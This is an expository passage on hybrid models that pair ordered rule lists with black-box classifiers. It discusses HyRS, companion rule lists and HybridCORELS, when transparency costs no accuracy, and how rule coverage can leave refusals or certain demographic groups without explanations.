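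Deleting a rule sends its inputs back to the black box unless a later rule matches them. If the lender deletes R1 from the three-rule model, R2 or R3 matches 11 of the 20 applicants that R1 handled, so transparency falls by only 9 points, from 60% to 51%.

With θ₁ = 0.01 and θ₂ = 0.05, each rule adds as much to the score as one error, and 20 points of transparency offset one error. The model with R1 and R2 scores 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.025 = 0.115, the best in the table.

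### Choosing how much the rules decide

In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) learn one ordered list of rules and let the user choose where a black box takes over, so a list of four rules offers five levels of transparency. Their program searches for the list that maximizes the area under the accuracy-transparency curve minus a penalty for each rule.

In a survey, 154 people, mostly students, chose between a rule and a black box after seeing the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms, about 60% when it was 5% less accurate, and about 30% when it was 25% less accurate. These differences in preference are a good reason to let users choose, although a student answering a questionnaire has less at stake than an applicant or a doctor.

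Both methods make it hard to get a particular level of transparency. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) found that HyRS's transparency on the Adult data jumped from 0% to about 50% as they raised its reward for transparency, and that repeated runs with the same settings gave different results. Their own program, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum transparency. It adapts the CORELS search to find the rules that meet this minimum and have the lowest CORELS objective, which is errors plus a penalty for each rule. An added term, β × (share left to the black box), is so small that it only breaks ties.

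HybridCORELS has two versions, which train the two parts in opposite orders:

- **Post** trains the black box first. The search then knows which examples the black box gets wrong and can choose rules that correct them. It can prove that no other rules would score better with that black box.
- **Pre** learns the rules first, on the assumption that the black box will make no avoidable errors. It then trains the black box on all the data, with extra weight on the examples that the rules leave to it. Its proof covers the whole model only if the black box turns out to be that good.

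Pre assumes such high accuracy from the black box that an extra rule can never improve its score, so it adds rules only until it reaches the minimum. The extra weight did raise the black box's accuracy on the inputs it handles by up to 2.3 percentage points.

### Is any transparency free?

Wang calls transparency free if the hybrid is as accurate as the black box alone. With three different black boxes, free transparency was 89–91% for predicting credit card default, 65–82% for reoffending and 61–82% for juvenile delinquency, but only 10–26% for the readmission of diabetes patients. None of these models had more than five rules.

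These figures are probably somewhat too high. Wang trained many models and reported the most transparent one that matched the black box on the test data, which favours models that happened to score well on those data. The juvenile test set had about 800 children, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

Ferry and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they chose their models on one part of the data and measured them on another. On the Adult data and a larger set of employment records, HybridCORELS matched the black box up to a transparency of about 70%. On the Broward County reoffending records, the Pre version did better than the black box alone at some transparency levels. One model classified 68.1% of test cases correctly, with three rules deciding 42.7% of all test cases. They suggest that simple rules reduce overfitting.

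One of Pan and colleagues' lists shows where free transparency comes from. It predicts from a survey whether a child will commit delinquency:

| Rule | Prediction | Children captured | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | yes | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | no | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | yes | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using the first rule does not lower overall accuracy, since the black box does no better on the same children. Using two rules lowers it by 0.2 points, and using all four lowers it by 1.1. The curve is flat and then falls because the black box's whole advantage is on the last sixth of the inputs.

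On some other datasets, the black box's advantage is spread over more of the cases. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), by Wang and Qihang Lin, reports that accuracy barely changed up to 50% transparency on the Adult data and 80% on the juvenile data. But accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose when the task was to predict who would accept a coupon or whom the New York police would frisk. On the frisking data, the best black box was only about two points more accurate than the best tree or rule model, much the same gap as on the juvenile data. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the first rules can replace the black box without reducing accuracy.

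Transparency can also reduce accuracy. Wang used a neural network to predict whether appeals for medical donations would fail, and it was right 96% of the time. A hybrid in which seven rules decided 82% of the cases was right only 77% of the time. But the rules had a harder task, because they used only facts available when an appeal began, while the network also used a week of later activity.

### Who is left to the black box

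The inputs that no rule covers are often the ones whose predictions most need an explanation. In Pan and colleagues' example, the black box is wrong about 30% of the time on the children whom the first rule doesn't capture. These are also the children at risk of being labelled delinquent. In one of Wang's models for the same data, a single rule predicts "no delinquency" for 78% of the children and no rule predicts delinquency, so every prediction of delinquency comes from the black box, without an explanation.

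Rewarding transparency encourages this pattern, because the broadest accurate rules usually predict the most common class. RIPPER does the reverse and leaves the most common class to its default rule. If most applicants deserve a loan, a hybrid may explain the approvals and leave the refusals to the black box, even though US lenders must give reasons for refusals. A lender could let the black box approve loans but send its refusals to an officer. In the model with R1 and R2, 15 of the 50 applicants left to the black box should be refused, so the officer would review about 15 cases.

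Some groups may also get reasons less often than others. In Ferry and colleagues' reoffending model, all three rules require an age of at least 24, so the black box decides every case for anyone younger. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures such gaps as the difference in transparency between the groups where it is highest and lowest. It compares groups by age, gender and race across thousands of hybrids, trained with four methods on three datasets. The gaps were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of the cases. In several settings they came close to 100 percentage points, with the rules deciding almost every case in one group and almost none in another. In the HyRS models for reoffending, African-American defendants generally had the lowest transparency of the racial groups.

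Jabbar Zare and colleagues then modified HybridCORELS to discard any set of rules with a gap of more than five points in the training data. The gaps on test data shrank considerably, with little change in accuracy or in the number of rules. The limit did not make decisions about individuals more consistent. Equally accurate models still differed in whether the rules or the black box decided a given person's case, so whether that person got a reason could depend on the training sample.
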